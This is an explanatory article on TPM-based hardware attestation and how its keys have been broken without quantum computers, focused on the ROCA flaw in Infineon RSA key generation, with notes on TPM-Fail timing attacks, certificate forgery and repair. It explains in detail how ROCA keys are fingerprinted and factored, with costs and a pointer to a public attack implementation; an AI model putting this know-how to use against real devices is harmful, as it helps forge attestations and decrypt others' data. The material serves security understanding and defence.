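# ROCA, TPM-Fail and other breaks of hardware attestation keys without quantum computers

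## How a chip proves its identity with a key

Hardware attestation lets a device prove to a remote party which device it is and what software it has started. The proof is a digital signature made with a secret key, which is stored in a chip that should never release it. Laptops, servers and routers contain such chips, and identity cards and login tokens contain similar ones. Some proposals for governing AI chips depend on the same kind of key. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly found ways around this protection without using a quantum computer. They have computed secret keys from public ones, recovered keys by measuring a chip while it runs, and found ways to get certificates for false keys.

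In a personal computer, the chip is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which keeps keys and signs reports about the computer. The classic TPM is a small, slow microcontroller with its own memory and random number generator. The operating system sends it commands and receives results, but never the private keys. A firmware TPM (fTPM) does the same job on a processor already in the computer. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim as preventing even an operating system under an attacker's full control from extracting the keys. Almost all modern computers have a TPM of the current generation, TPM 2.0. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, wrote the specifications for both TPM 2.0 and the older TPM 1.2.

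### The keys inside a TPM

Hardware attestation relies on pairs of keys. The owner of a pair publishes one half and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public half, and only the private half can decrypt it. The owner can also use the private half to produce a signature that anyone can check with the public half. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what a public key belongs to, so a stranger who trusts the signer can trust the key.

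Each TPM has a long-lived key that identifies it, called the endorsement key (EK). In TPM 2.0, a fixed procedure derives the EK pair from a seed and a template. The seed is a large random number unique to the chip, generated by either the TPM or its manufacturer. The template is a public description of the type of key wanted. The same seed and template always give the same pair, so a TPM can discard its EK and make it again when needed. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half of the pair.

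To protect privacy, the EK on a personal device normally does not sign the TPM's reports. The EK stays the same for the life of the machine, so its signature would let every service recognise that machine. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile For TPM Family 2.0; Level 0* (2024) therefore recommends an EK that can only decrypt. Servers, routers and other equipment without a personal user may have an EK that signs.

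The TPM signs reports with a separate attestation key (AK), which older texts call the attestation identity key (AIK). The TPM creates the AK internally and restricts it so that it can sign reports the TPM composed itself, but not imitations supplied by software on the computer.

A TPM has room for only a few private keys, so it encrypts the rest under its storage root key (SRK), and the computer keeps them on its disk. To use one, the computer loads the encrypted key into the TPM, which decrypts it inside the chip.

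### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to admit a laptop to its network only if the laptop has started approved software. The laptop first needs an AK that the company can trust. The company therefore runs a certificate authority (CA), a server that issues certificates. Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) lists four usual steps for the enrolment:

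1. The laptop's TPM creates an AK, and the laptop sends the CA the public half together with the certificate of its EK.
2. The CA checks the manufacturer's signature on the EK certificate, picks a random secret and encrypts it to the EK. It ties this challenge to the exact AK it has received.
3. The laptop passes the challenge to its TPM. The TPM decrypts it with the EK, but releases the secret only if the AK in question is present and matches.
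4. The laptop returns the secret, and the CA issues a certificate for the AK.

The EK signs nothing in this exchange. According to *Credential Activation*, a guide from Google's open-source attestation project, a correct answer still proves that the AK is in the same TPM as the EK and has the properties the CA requires, such as never leaving the chip. This holds only if no one else can open the challenge and the TPM checks the AK correctly. If either condition fails, the CA will certify a key that no TPM protects.

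With the AK enrolled, the TPM can report on software. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, follow the process for routers and switches, and a laptop works in much the same way. When the machine starts, each piece of software measures the next one before launching it. To measure means to compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The hash goes into a log and also into one of the TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs), of which a TPM has between eight and 24. Software cannot write to a PCR directly. It can only extend it:

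new PCR value = H(old PCR value, new measurement)

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Malicious software that starts late in the sequence cannot erase its own trace, because the TPM has no command that subtracts a measurement.

The company's verifier, the party that checks the attestation, now sends the laptop a fresh random number. The TPM packs this number and the current PCR values into a structure called a quote and signs it with the AK. The fresh number stops an attacker from replaying an old quote. (Specifications call it a nonce, a word with a second meaning in cryptography, explained below.) The verifier receives the quote, the log and the AK certificate. It checks the signature, recomputes the PCR values from the log and compares them with those in the quote. The log needs no signature, since any change to it would produce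 a mismatch. Last, the verifier compares each log entry with a list of approved software.

Attestation has limits even when the keys are perfect. No earlier code measures the first code that runs, so the verifier has to trust it. A quote covers what the machine started, so an attack on a program that is already running may not show up in it. Fedorkow and colleagues also warn that if a thief moves a TPM into a counterfeit device, the counterfeit may become indistinguishable from the real one. They skip the enrolment through a CA because their network devices leave the factory with a certified AK.

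### What an attacker gains from each key

An attacker with the private half of an EK can pose as that TPM to any CA that trusts its manufacturer. The attacker makes a key pair in ordinary software, presents it as an AK and decrypts the CA's challenge with the EK, all without a TPM. The CA then certifies a key stored on the attacker's disk, which the attacker can use to sign a report of any software state. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes the attacker as signing a new key pair with the stolen EK. This works if the EK can sign, but EKs can usually only decrypt, so the attacker normally has to use the challenge. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt the challenge and get the same false certificate without learning the EK.

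An attacker who steals an AK can forge quotes that pass at once, because the CA has already certified the key. But the key works for only one device, cannot decrypt the challenges used to enrol further keys, and loses its value when the CA revokes its certificate.

The SRK decrypts the keys stored outside the chip. In the classic design, a user creates the SRK by taking ownership of the TPM. Nemec and colleagues point out that anyone who factors this SRK can decrypt every private key the TPM has ever exported under it, and can read data the TPM has sealed to one machine. If the exported keys include an AK, the attacker can also forge attestations. The researchers give the example of a stolen laptop whose disk is encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker in the mode that combines the TPM with a PIN. Factoring the SRK would let the thief decrypt the disk without the PIN. They did not carry out this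 attack, partly because of the cost of factoring a 2048-bit key.

Each of these keys belongs to a single device. The key a manufacturer uses to sign EK certificates would be far more useful to a thief, who could certify any number of fake TPMs with it. The Trusted Computing Group's profile for EK certificates leaves recovery from such a theft to the manufacturers.

### RSA and ECDSA

Most of the keys in these cases belong to one of two systems. RSA fits in three lines:

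An RSA key pair is made from two large secret primes, p and q. The public key is (N, e), where N = pq and e is a second number. The private key is d = e⁻¹ mod (p − 1)(q − 1).

Here "mod" means the remainder after division, and e⁻¹ is the number that gives remainder 1 when multiplied by e. Anyone who can split N back into p and q can compute d from the third line. If p and q are well-chosen primes of 1,024 bits each, no known method can split N on ordinary computers in any reasonable time, but poorly chosen primes can make it feasible.

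The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) uses a fixed rule for adding points on a curve. The curve and a starting point P are public, as is n, the number of different points produced by repeatedly adding P. The private key is a random number d, and the public key is the point Q = dP, the sum of d copies of P. Computing Q from d is fast, but finding d from Q is infeasible on ordinary computers.

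To sign a message m, the chip picks a new secret random number k, the nonce. It computes the point kP and takes its horizontal coordinate, mod n, as r. Then it computes

s = k⁻¹(H(m) + dr) mod n

and the signature is the pair (r, s). An attacker who sees the message and the signature knows H(m), r, s and n. Two unknowns remain, d and k, in a single equation, and that is what protects the key. Now suppose that the attacker learns k for just one signature. Multiplying both sides by k gives

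sk = H(m) + dr mod n

and moving H(m) across and dividing by r gives

d = r⁻¹(sk − H(m)) mod n.

An attacker who knows k can compute the private key d with school algebra, as an example with small numbers shows. Let n = 23, d = 7, H(m) = 10 and k = 5, and suppose the curve gives r = 3. The inverse of 5 mod 23 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 leaves remainder 1, so s = 14 × (10 + 3 × 7) mod 23 = 20. The attacker computes 20 × 5 − 10 = 90, which leaves remainder 21. The inverse of 3 is 8, and 8 × 21 = 168 leaves remainder 7, which is d. In practice n has about 256 bits, and the calculation still takes a computer no noticeable time. The attacker can confirm the answer by checking that dP equals the public key Q.

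A chip that signs with ECDSA must therefore guard every nonce as carefully as the key itself. An attacker who learns just a few bits of the nonce in each of many signatures can recover d using lattice reduction, an algorithm that finds short vectors in a grid of integer points.

### Three ways to fail

The cases since 2017 fall into three groups, according to what the attacker needs. In the worst group, the attacker needs only the public key. The chip has generated its key pair so badly that the attacker can compute the private key from the public key, as with the RSA keys of Infineon chips in 2017 (ROCA). The attacker never touches the device, so its owner has nothing to notice. Certificates make the attack easier because they distribute public keys.

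A chip can also leak information about a sound key while using it, through timing, power use, emissions or memory traffic. Cryptographers call such a path a side channel. Moghimi and colleagues recovered signing keys from the time that TPMs took to sign. An attack like this often requires thousands of measurements. It also requires access to the working device, over a network or at close range, and the leak is more serious when less access is needed.

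An attacker can also forge attestations while every key in the TPM stays secret, if the procedure that separates keys inside a TPM from keys outside it fails. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes a TPM that kept the name of an outside key in a memory slot after deleting the key. An attacker with administrator rights on the computer could use the leftover name to get a certificate for that outside key. The groups can overlap. In the decryption flaw described above, the TPM leaks the contents of the CA's challenge, and the attacker uses them to get a false key accepted.

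A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve keys even in a flawless chip, because it could factor N and compute d from Q. The failures described here all depend on a mistake in the chip, its firmware or the procedure around it, and attackers can exploit them with ordinary computers.

### The means of repair

The fastest response is usually for the issuer to revoke the key's certificate, so that verifiers that check for revocation reject the key. This stops the attacker, but it also stops the rightful device until it has a new key. The issuer must also know which certificates to revoke, and the enrolment process can make that hard to determine. To protect its privacy, a laptop may send the CA its own EK certificate along with those of other TPMs. The CA encrypts the same secret to each EK and learns only that the AK belongs to one of those TPMs. If one of the EKs later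 proves weak, the CA cannot tell from this exchange whether the AK depended on it. *How To Bind A TPM's Attestation Keys With Its Endorsement Key* (2023) proposes a stronger link between the two keys that would let an authority revoke an AK once its EK is compromised, and reports a working implementation on a real TPM.

An AK is easy to replace, since the TPM creates a new one on command and enrolment runs again. Replacing an EK is harder. TPM 1.2 offers no way to change it, according to Nemec and colleagues. TPM 2.0 has a command that replaces the seed, after which nobody can recreate the old EKs and their certificates become useless. But the new EK has no factory certificate, so someone has to verify that it is in a genuine TPM and then vouch for it. Computer makers can also block the command, and they have good reason to do so on equipment identified by its EK. If a flaw affects only RSA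 or only elliptic-curve keys, the owner of a TPM that supports both can switch to an EK of the other type. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) compares this switch to the coming move from both systems to ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers.

Replacing attestation keys and certificates is not a lasting fix if the firmware still generates weak keys or leaks good ones, so the firmware has to be updated first. TPM updates are rare and awkward. The TPM's manufacturer has to write the update, and the computer's manufacturer often has to package it for each model. An update doesn't secure a key that an attacker already has or invalidate a false certificate already in circulation. For its 2026 decryption flaw, the Trusted Computing Group strongly recommends first updating the firmware, then revoking all attestation keys and issuing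 new certificates.

A verifier may want evidence that the update took place, and can refuse any TPM below a minimum firmware version. But the suspect device itself reports that version. In the consortium's 2025 protocol, the CA encrypts a temporary signing key to the EK, and the TPM uses that key to sign a statement containing the AK's identity and the current firmware version. This works only if the EK is secure, because an attacker who holds the EK can decrypt the temporary key and sign any version number the CA would accept.

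Newer TPMs can close that gap with a firmware-limited EK. The bootloader, a small program that starts before the main firmware, hashes the firmware and derives the EK from that hash and a secret of its own. New firmware therefore gets a new EK, which the bootloader certifies and the old firmware cannot reproduce. If someone stole the old EK, verifiers can refuse it because it belongs to the old firmware version. Security then depends on the bootloader and its secret. Older TPMs lack this feature, and some also allow downgrades to earlier firmware, so the consortium advises verifiers to repeat their checks rather than trust a TPM forever after one successful update.

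If the faulty code is in read-only memory, it cannot be updated and the owner has to replace the chip. Nemec and colleagues found that this applies to programmable smartcards, whose operating system and basic libraries cannot change once the card is in use. They expected vulnerable cards to remain on sale for several years.

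## ROCA: how Infineon chips generated RSA keys that could be factored

The smartcards that nobody can update run a software library from Infineon Technologies, a German company and one of the three largest makers of secure chips. From 2012 at the latest, this library generated RSA keys so weak that an attacker can compute the private key from the public one. The flaw is called ROCA, short for Return of Coppersmith's Attack, after the mathematical method used to exploit it.

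Nemec and colleagues recount that in 2013 another team examined 3.2 million RSA keys from Taiwanese identity cards and recovered the private halves of more than 180 of them, because the random number generator had failed on some of the cards. ROCA comes instead from the library's method of generating primes, so it affects every RSA key that a vulnerable chip generates, even if the chip's random number generator works properly. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the disclosure page of the research centre that found the flaw, adds that the researchers saw no fault in how the same chips generate elliptic-curve keys or use imported RSA keys.

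### Finding the structure from exported keys

Infineon kept the library's design secret, and its code can't be read from the chips. The researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic, studied only the keys the library generated. Programmable smartcards can generate an RSA key pair and export both the public and private keys, so the group could collect as many of the library's primes as it wanted.

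The first clue came from *The Million-Key Question*, in which Švenda, Nemec and colleagues tested whether a public key reveals which software made it. They generated more than 60 million key pairs with 22 software libraries and 16 smartcards. Many libraries leave small traces in their keys, which are usually harmless. The widely used OpenSSL library, for example, never picks a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Keys from Infineon cards had a much more unusual pattern, which a technical report by Švenda and colleagues (2016) had already identified, according to Nemec's doctoral thesis, *Challenging RSA cryptosystem implementations* (2019).

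Large primes divided by 11 normally leave each remainder from 1 to 10 about equally often, but the Infineon primes left only 1 or 10. They left only 1, 10 or 26 of the 36 possible remainders when divided by 37. The public number N had the same restriction. The remainders looked normal for 7 and various other small primes.

The researchers then looked at several small primes at once. In the slides for a talk, *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*, Nemec, Sýs and colleagues give an example with 7 × 11 × 37 = 2849. If the restrictions were independent, N could leave 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 different remainders when divided by 2849. It left only six: 1, 10, 100, 1000, 1453 and 285. These are successive powers of 10 mod 2849, and the next power is 1 again, so 10 generates the whole list. The pattern held as the researchers added more primes to the product, and the smallest number that generated every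 list was 65537, which leaves 10 when divided by 2849. Many RSA keys also use 65537 as the public number e, but that is unrelated to the flaw.

The group dates its discovery to the end of January 2017.

### How the library builds its primes

Every prime in these keys has the form

p = kM + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed number, the product of the first primes: 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on. For a 512-bit key, M is the product of the first 39 primes, up to 167. The chip picks k and a at random for p, and picks new values for q.

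This form saves time because it excludes candidates that small primes divide. To find a prime, a chip picks and tests candidates until one is prime. The test is slow on a smartcard, and most random candidates fail because a small prime such as 3 or 7 divides them. No power of 65537 has a prime factor in common with M, because 65537 is itself a prime and is not one of the primes in M. Adding a multiple of M does not change this, so in a 512-bit key no prime up to 167 can divide a candidate.

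Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier had published a similar method for small devices in 2006. Their method starts each search from a new random remainder and multiplies it by a constant after every failed test. It can produce any suitable remainder and loses about half a bit of randomness. Infineon's version has no random starting point, so its remainders are always powers of 65537. Nemec and colleagues think the designers most likely wanted speed. Bernstein and Lange suspect in *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017) that Infineon oversimplified the method. They also point out that someone could plant such a weakness and later plead ignorance, though they offer no evidence that anyone did.

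The shortcut removes much of the randomness. Each prime in a 512-bit key is 256 bits long, but M takes up 219 of those bits. That leaves 37 random bits in k, and a contributes another 62. The chip therefore draws each prime from about 2^99 numbers instead of about 2^256. That is still too many for an attacker to try one by one, and each prime in a 2048-bit key has about 310 random bits. The keys are weak because the attacker knows the formula and M, and can use them to avoid most of the search.

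A small example shows why the powers of 65537 cover so few remainders. Let M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. There are 48 numbers below 210 that share no factor with it, and a good generator would use them all. Since 65537 leaves 17 when divided by 210, its powers mod 210 are the powers of 17:

17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173, 1

The powers of 17 repeat after 12 steps, so they reach only 12 of the 48 suitable remainders. They repeat every 2 steps mod 3, every 4 steps mod 5 and every 6 steps mod 7, and the least common multiple of 2, 4 and 6 is 12. The number of suitable remainders is the product, 2 × 4 × 6 = 48. Bernstein and Lange note that no other base would reach more than 12. The gap widens quickly as M gains primes. For a 512-bit key, there are about 2^216 suitable remainders, and the powers of 65537 reach about 2^62 of them.

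Suppose the chip makes a key with this small M. For the first prime, it picks k = 1 and a = 1, which gives p = 210 + 17 = 227. For the second, it picks k = 2 and a = 2, which gives q = 420 + 79 = 499. Both are prime, and the public number is N = 227 × 499 = 113273.

### A fingerprint in the public key

Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents. If p is 65537^a mod M and q is 65537^b mod M, then

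N = 65537^(a + b) mod M

so the public number is also a power of 65537. In the example, 113273 leaves 83 when divided by 210, and 83 is 17^3 mod 210. The exponent 3 is the sum of the two secret exponents, 1 and 2. Anyone can calculate the sum from N, though not the two parts.

This gives a test for vulnerable keys. If some exponent c satisfies N = 65537^c mod M, Infineon's recipe almost certainly produced the key. Finding c is a discrete logarithm problem, which is usually very hard, but here it is easy because the length of the cycle has only small prime factors. For a 512-bit key, the cycle has about 2^62 steps, but its length has no prime factor larger than 83. The standard Pohlig–Hellman algorithm finds c modulo each small factor and then combines the results. This takes a few hundred small steps, which an ordinary laptop completes in microseconds.

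The testing tool that the group released is simpler still. A contributor to the question-and-answer site Cryptography Stack Exchange pointed out that it checks relations such as N² mod 11 = 1, N³ mod 37 = 1 and N⁶ mod 97 = 1. An ordinary key has a 1 in 5 chance of meeting the first condition, a 1 in 12 chance of meeting the second and a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the third. Only about one ordinary key in 960 meets all three, and checking more primes makes an accidental match even less likely.

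With the toy value M = 210, a key not generated by Infineon's library would pass the full test one time in four, because 12 of the 48 remainders are powers of 17. With the M for 512-bit keys, the chance is 2^62 divided by 2^216, or 2^−154, which is effectively zero. The same M also works for longer keys, because it divides the larger values of M that they use. Nemec and colleagues ran the test on 3 million keys from Infineon's library and 1 million from OpenSSL. It flagged all of the Infineon keys and none of the OpenSSL keys.

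Owners can use the test to find out whether they need new keys, and attackers can use it to pick out the weak keys in a large collection before spending money on factoring. Nemec and colleagues ran it on several public collections. A server for PGP keys, which people use to sign and encrypt email, held 2,892 vulnerable keys, of which 956 had lengths that the group could factor in practice. Many seem to have come from the YubiKey 4, a login token with an Infineon chip, and 436 had the token's name in the owner's details. Among 4.7 million login keys of developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, they found 447 vulnerable keys, some of which gave access to very popular software projects.

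Among more than 100 million web certificates, researchers found only 15 distinct vulnerable keys, nearly all apparently connected with the remote control of industrial equipment. Most of these keys had first digits outside the range that Infineon's chips produce, so the researchers suspect that a different program used the same method. They found no vulnerable keys among the certificate authorities that browsers trust.

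The flaw did far more damage in devices with secure chips, including TPMs and Estonian identity cards. CRoCS had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys by October 2017 and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices.

### From the fingerprint to the factors

The fingerprint shows that a key is weak, but the attacker still has to find p and q. To find them, Nemec and colleagues adapted a method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in 1996. Given N and partial knowledge of one of its prime factors, the method recovers the whole factor. The partial knowledge has to amount to at least half the bits of the prime, which is a quarter of the bits of N. It can be the leading or final digits of p, or the remainder when p is divided by a large known number.

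The last option fits Infineon's keys. If the attacker guesses a correctly, 65537^a mod M equals p mod M, and the box finds k, the only remaining unknown. If the guess is wrong, the box returns nothing that divides N, and the attacker tries the next value of a.

The attacker starts from the expression xM + r, where r is the guessed remainder. When x equals the secret k, this expression equals p. The attacker does not know p but does know N, which is a multiple of p. By multiplying powers of the expression by powers of N and x, the attacker can write down many polynomials whose values at x = k are all divisible by the same high power of p. Any sum of multiples of these polynomials has the same property. Lattice reduction finds such a sum with coefficients so small that its value at x = k must be less than that power of p. Since the value is also divisible by that power, it must be zero. This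 gives the attacker an ordinary equation with k as a solution, which standard algebra software solves in moments.

Applied directly, the attack fails because there are too many values of a to guess. A 2048-bit key would need about 2^255 attempts. But M has many more bits than the method requires. For a 2048-bit key the method needs 512 bits, and M has 971. The researchers therefore replaced M with a smaller number, M′, which they made by leaving out some of its primes. Since M′ divides M, the prime p still has the same form:

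p = k′M′ + (65537^a′ mod M′)

The new k′ is larger than k, but this does not matter as long as M′ has enough bits. The powers of 65537 repeat much sooner mod M′, so there are far fewer values of a′ to guess.

In the toy key, the fourth root of 113273 is about 18, so any M′ comfortably above 18 will work. 210 is larger than necessary, and removing its factor of 7 gives M′ = 30. The powers of 17 mod 30 are 17, 19, 23 and 1, so the number of possible exponents falls from twelve to four. The primes still fit the form, since 227 = 7 × 30 + 17 and 499 = 16 × 30 + 19.

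The fingerprint halves the remaining work. N leaves a remainder of 23 mod 30, which is 17^3 mod 30, so the two secret exponents add up to 3 mod 4. The possible pairs are 0 and 3, or 1 and 2. Each pair contains either a 2 or a 3, and finding one prime is enough, so the attacker only has to try those two exponents. Exponent 2 gives the remainder 19, so the attacker looks for a factor of the form 30k′ + 19. With k′ = 16 this gives 499, and 113273 / 499 = 227. With numbers this small, the attacker can find k′ by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. In a 2048-bit key, k′ has about 470 bits, so the attacker needs Coppersmith's method.

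The main difficulty in the attack is choosing M′ well. Leaving out a prime is worthwhile if it makes the cycle much shorter while removing few bits from M′. For a 512-bit key, leaving out 167 shortens M′ by 7.4 bits and makes the cycle 83 times shorter. To make the cycle 17 times shorter, the attacker has to leave out both 103 and 137, which shortens M′ by 13.8 bits. If M′ gets too close to the minimum size, each attempt becomes slow because the lattice has to be larger. Nemec and colleagues used a computer search to balance the number of attempts against the time each one takes. The search has to run only once for each key length, because its result works for every key of that length.

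For 2048-bit keys, the researchers chose an M′ of about 553 bits, which cut the number of attempts from 2^255 to about 21 billion, each taking roughly a fifth of a second.

### Why some longer keys are easier to factor

Some longer Infineon keys are easier to factor than shorter ones, whereas well-made RSA keys always get harder to factor as they get longer. This happens because the library uses only four values of M, while the number of bits that Coppersmith's method needs keeps growing with N. For example, all key lengths from 1984 to 3936 bits share the same M. Near the bottom of that range, the attacker can leave many primes out of M and still have enough bits, but near the top the attacker has few or none to spare. At the next key length, the library switches to a larger M, and the attack becomes easier again.

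The table gives Nemec and colleagues' results for common key lengths. The times are worst cases on one core of a 2014 server processor, and the average is half as long. The prices are for renting computers from Amazon in 2017.

| Key length (bits) | Bits in M | Bits the method needs | Attempts | Longest time on one core | Highest rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 219 | 128 | 600,000 | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
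| 1024 | 475 | 256 | 550 million | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2048 | 971 | 512 | 21 billion | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 | 971 | 768 | 8 × 10^29 | 2.84 × 10^25 years | $8 × 10^27 |
| 4096 | 1,962 | 1,024 | 4 × 10^16 | 1.28 billion years | $366 billion |

A 3072-bit key is much safer than a 4096-bit one. It has the same M as a 2048-bit key, but factoring it requires 256 more known bits, so the attacker can leave very few primes out of M. Each attempt also takes longer, about 19 minutes, because the attacker has little information to spare and needs a much larger lattice. For the same reason, a 1280-bit key is harder to factor than a 2048-bit key.

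At 3936 bits the method needs 984 known bits and M has only 971, so the attack does not work. It also fails at 1952 bits, the top of the next lower range of key lengths. CRoCS lists three ranges in which factoring takes 1,000 CPU-years or less (a CPU-year is one processor core working for a year): 512 to 704 bits, 992 to 1216 bits and 1984 to 2144 bits. The most common key lengths at the time, 1024 and 2048 bits, are both near the bottom of a range, where the keys are weakest. TPM 1.2 supports only 2048-bit RSA keys, so its users could not switch to a safer length.

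For users who had to keep a vulnerable chip, Nemec and colleagues suggested 3936-bit keys, or 1952-bit keys if the chip was limited to 2048 bits. These keys are still considerably less random than they should be, and CRoCS called using them a last resort because someone might improve the attack.

### What the researchers tested and what they calculated

The evidence is strongest for the short keys. Nemec and colleagues tested the figures of 1.93 hours for 512-bit keys and 97.1 days for 1024-bit keys directly, by factoring several randomly chosen keys of those lengths.

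The researchers tested the attack on unusually easy 2048-bit keys rather than a random one, which could have taken a single core more than a century to factor. They generated 137,000 key pairs of that length on a vulnerable card and exported the private keys. Knowing the primes, they could calculate how many attempts the attack would need for each key. They ran it on the 24 easiest, which needed about 2 million attempts or fewer, and each run finished within a week. The hardest 2048-bit key would need about 10,000 times as many attempts.

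The worst case of 140.8 CPU-years is therefore an extrapolation, but a safe one, because every attempt involves the same calculation and takes the same time wherever it falls in the list. The researchers knew the exact number of possible exponents and had measured the time per attempt. The 24 runs confirmed that the total time grows in proportion to the number of attempts. The work can also be split evenly among computers, with each searching its own part of the list. With 1,000 cores, the worst case falls to about 51 days.

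The dollar figures are less certain. Nemec and colleagues timed one attempt on a rented Amazon computer, at $0.10 an hour for two cores, and multiplied by the number of attempts. They also estimated the cost for an attacker who owns the machines and breaks so many keys that the main expense is electricity rather than the purchase price. They put the electricity at no more than $944 for a 2048-bit key and $1.78 for a 1024-bit key.

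A higher figure, €80,000 in cloud computing for one key, also circulated in 2017. It appears in anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), an account of the affair on a personal site, and an Estonian estimate of the cost of election fraud relied on it. According to the news site SecurityWeek, the figure came from an earlier version of the algorithm, and the researchers later reduced the cost to $20,000. That matches the average case in their paper, which is half of $40,305.

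### Disclosure, and a reconstruction within a week

The group reported the flaw to Infineon on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public, while it worked with Infineon and other companies on repairs. On 16 October it announced the flaw, the cost of the attack and the tool for testing keys. It withheld the factoring method until it released the full paper on 30 October. It presented the work at a conference in Dallas on 2 November.

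Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange wanted to see how much protection the two-week delay gave. They started from the source code of the testing tool, which lists the remainders that a vulnerable key can leave. In their first note, on Bernstein's site cr.yp.to (2017), they recognised 1, 10 and 26 as the powers of 10 mod 37, and guessed that p and q had the same restriction as N. A day later they guessed that the library used powers of one number modulo a product of many primes, which the researchers confirmed.

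On 20 October Bernstein and Lange returned to the problem and tested published PGP keys. In their email to the researchers, also on cr.yp.to (2017), they reported hundreds of weak keys among roughly a million. They divided the public numbers of such keys by 2 × 11 × 37 × 97 × 331 and found only six different remainders, where independent restrictions would have allowed 72. All six were remainders of powers of 65537. The researchers' paper was still unpublished, but its title was already public and mentioned Coppersmith's attack. Mathematicians had known since 1998 how to find a factor of N from that factor's remainder modulo any number above the fourth root of N. Bernstein and Lange combined these pieces into a working attack, and the researchers confirmed that it broke real Infineon keys.

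Bernstein and Lange had the main ideas within a day. Within a week, working part time, they had a program that factored 2048-bit keys 5 to 25% faster than the group's announced time. They stress that this was not an independent discovery, since they started from the group's announcement. They argue that the testing tool had already revealed the essential information. Owners could not have counted on the two weeks of secrecy to protect them from a capable attacker.

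The eight months before the announcement are harder to judge. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu used the time to prepare software updates and instructions, which they had released by 16 October. Bernstein (2017) still complained that Infineon had delayed public awareness for nine months, during which owners could not protect themselves. The complaint is strongest if attackers already knew of the flaw. Bernstein and Lange's best guess is that serious attackers had found it years earlier and were quietly using it. They point out that the 2016 study had publicly described the odd remainders, and that anyone with a few Infineon keys could have noticed them. An earlier attack was therefore possible, but factoring leaves no trace on the device, so it may never be possible to find out whether one took place.

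### Later improvements and the cost today

Nemec and colleagues did not release their factoring program. They expected honest researchers to write their own from the description, and others have since done so. One version, *Implementation of the ROCA attack (CVE-2017-15361)* by GitHub user brunoproduit, includes the original attack, a faster one and a version for computing clusters, so an attacker no longer has to work out the mathematics.

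The faster attack uses a further flaw in the random numbers. In keys exported from one model of Infineon card, the exponent a′ is less random than the 2017 paper assumed, because its leading bit is always the same and it is usually even. *ROCA rünnaku optimiseerimine (CVE-2017-15361)*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu in Estonia, reports that the worst case for 2048-bit keys falls from 140.8 CPU-years to 35.2 for 90% of keys and to 70.4 for the other 10%. These figures are consistent with this flaw, since the fixed bit halves the search and trying even exponents first halves it again when the exponent is even. An attacker might not get the same speedup against a chip that chooses its exponents differently.

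At Amazon's 2017 prices, spending 35.2 CPU-years on a single 2048-bit key would cost about $10,000, and the average key would cost about half that. An attacker with idle machines would pay at most around $240 for electricity. Both figures are probably too high for 2026, since they assume processors from 2014. They also leave out graphics processors and purpose-built hardware, which Nemec and colleagues did not try.

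In 2017, Bernstein and Lange believed the real cost was thousands of times lower than €80,000, or less than €80 per key. Their program was at most 25% faster than the original, which does not explain such a large difference, but they saw many possible improvements that they had not implemented. Combining the electricity estimate with the Tartu speed-up gives about $120 for an average key, which is not far from their claim. Renting computers at retail prices costs much more. Even at those prices, a small criminal group could afford to factor a 2048-bit key from a vulnerable chip, usually in less than two weeks on 1,000 rented cores.

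The longer keys remain harder to factor. Even if the same fourfold gain applied to 4096-bit keys, factoring one would still take about 300 million CPU-years in the worst case. Nemec and colleagues could not rule out a fundamentally better method, and advised owners of these keys to replace them too.

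## Replacing the weak RSA keys in TPMs after ROCA

Replacing the weak keys in a TPM took longer than replacing a weak PGP key, which its owner can do by generating a new key on any computer and publishing it. The TPM would keep generating weak keys until it had new firmware, and disk encryption, company networks and attestation services already relied on the old ones. Infineon, the computer's manufacturer, the owner and the operator of each service all had to act to complete the repair.

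### How many TPMs generated weak keys

Nemec and colleagues tested 41 laptop models with TPMs from six manufacturers and found that 10 of them (24%) generated weak keys. Every Infineon chip in a laptop introduced in 2013 or later had the flaw, whether TPM 1.2 or TPM 2.0. Chips in older laptops, with firmware versions from 1.02 to 3.19, generated sound keys.

The count may be slightly too high. The paper also gives ten as the number of laptops with Infineon chips of any age, and the two figures can't both be right if some of those laptops had the older, sound chips. The researchers caution against applying the percentage to all TPMs in use. The sample was of laptop models, so it gave rare and popular laptops equal weight.

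The earliest weak firmware version in the sample was 4.32, but the researchers had no chip with a version between 3.19 and 4.32. Infineon's *Introduction of TPM firmware security update regarding RSA key generation* (2017) lists 22 vulnerable versions, the earliest of which is 4.23. This confidential note to customers, which a parts distributor has posted online, is dated 6 October 2017, ten days before the public announcement.

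| Chip | TPM generation | Vulnerable firmware | Repaired firmware | Planned delivery of repaired chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLB 9645 | 1.2 | 133.32, 149.32 | 133.33 | January 2018 |
| SLB 9655, SLB 9656 | 1.2 | 4.23, 4.31, 4.32, 4.33 | 4.34 | February 2018 |
| SLB 9660 | 1.2 | 4.40, 4.42 | 4.43 | November 2017 |
| SLB 9670 | 1.2 | 6.10, 6.40, 6.41, 6.42 | 6.43 | December 2017 |
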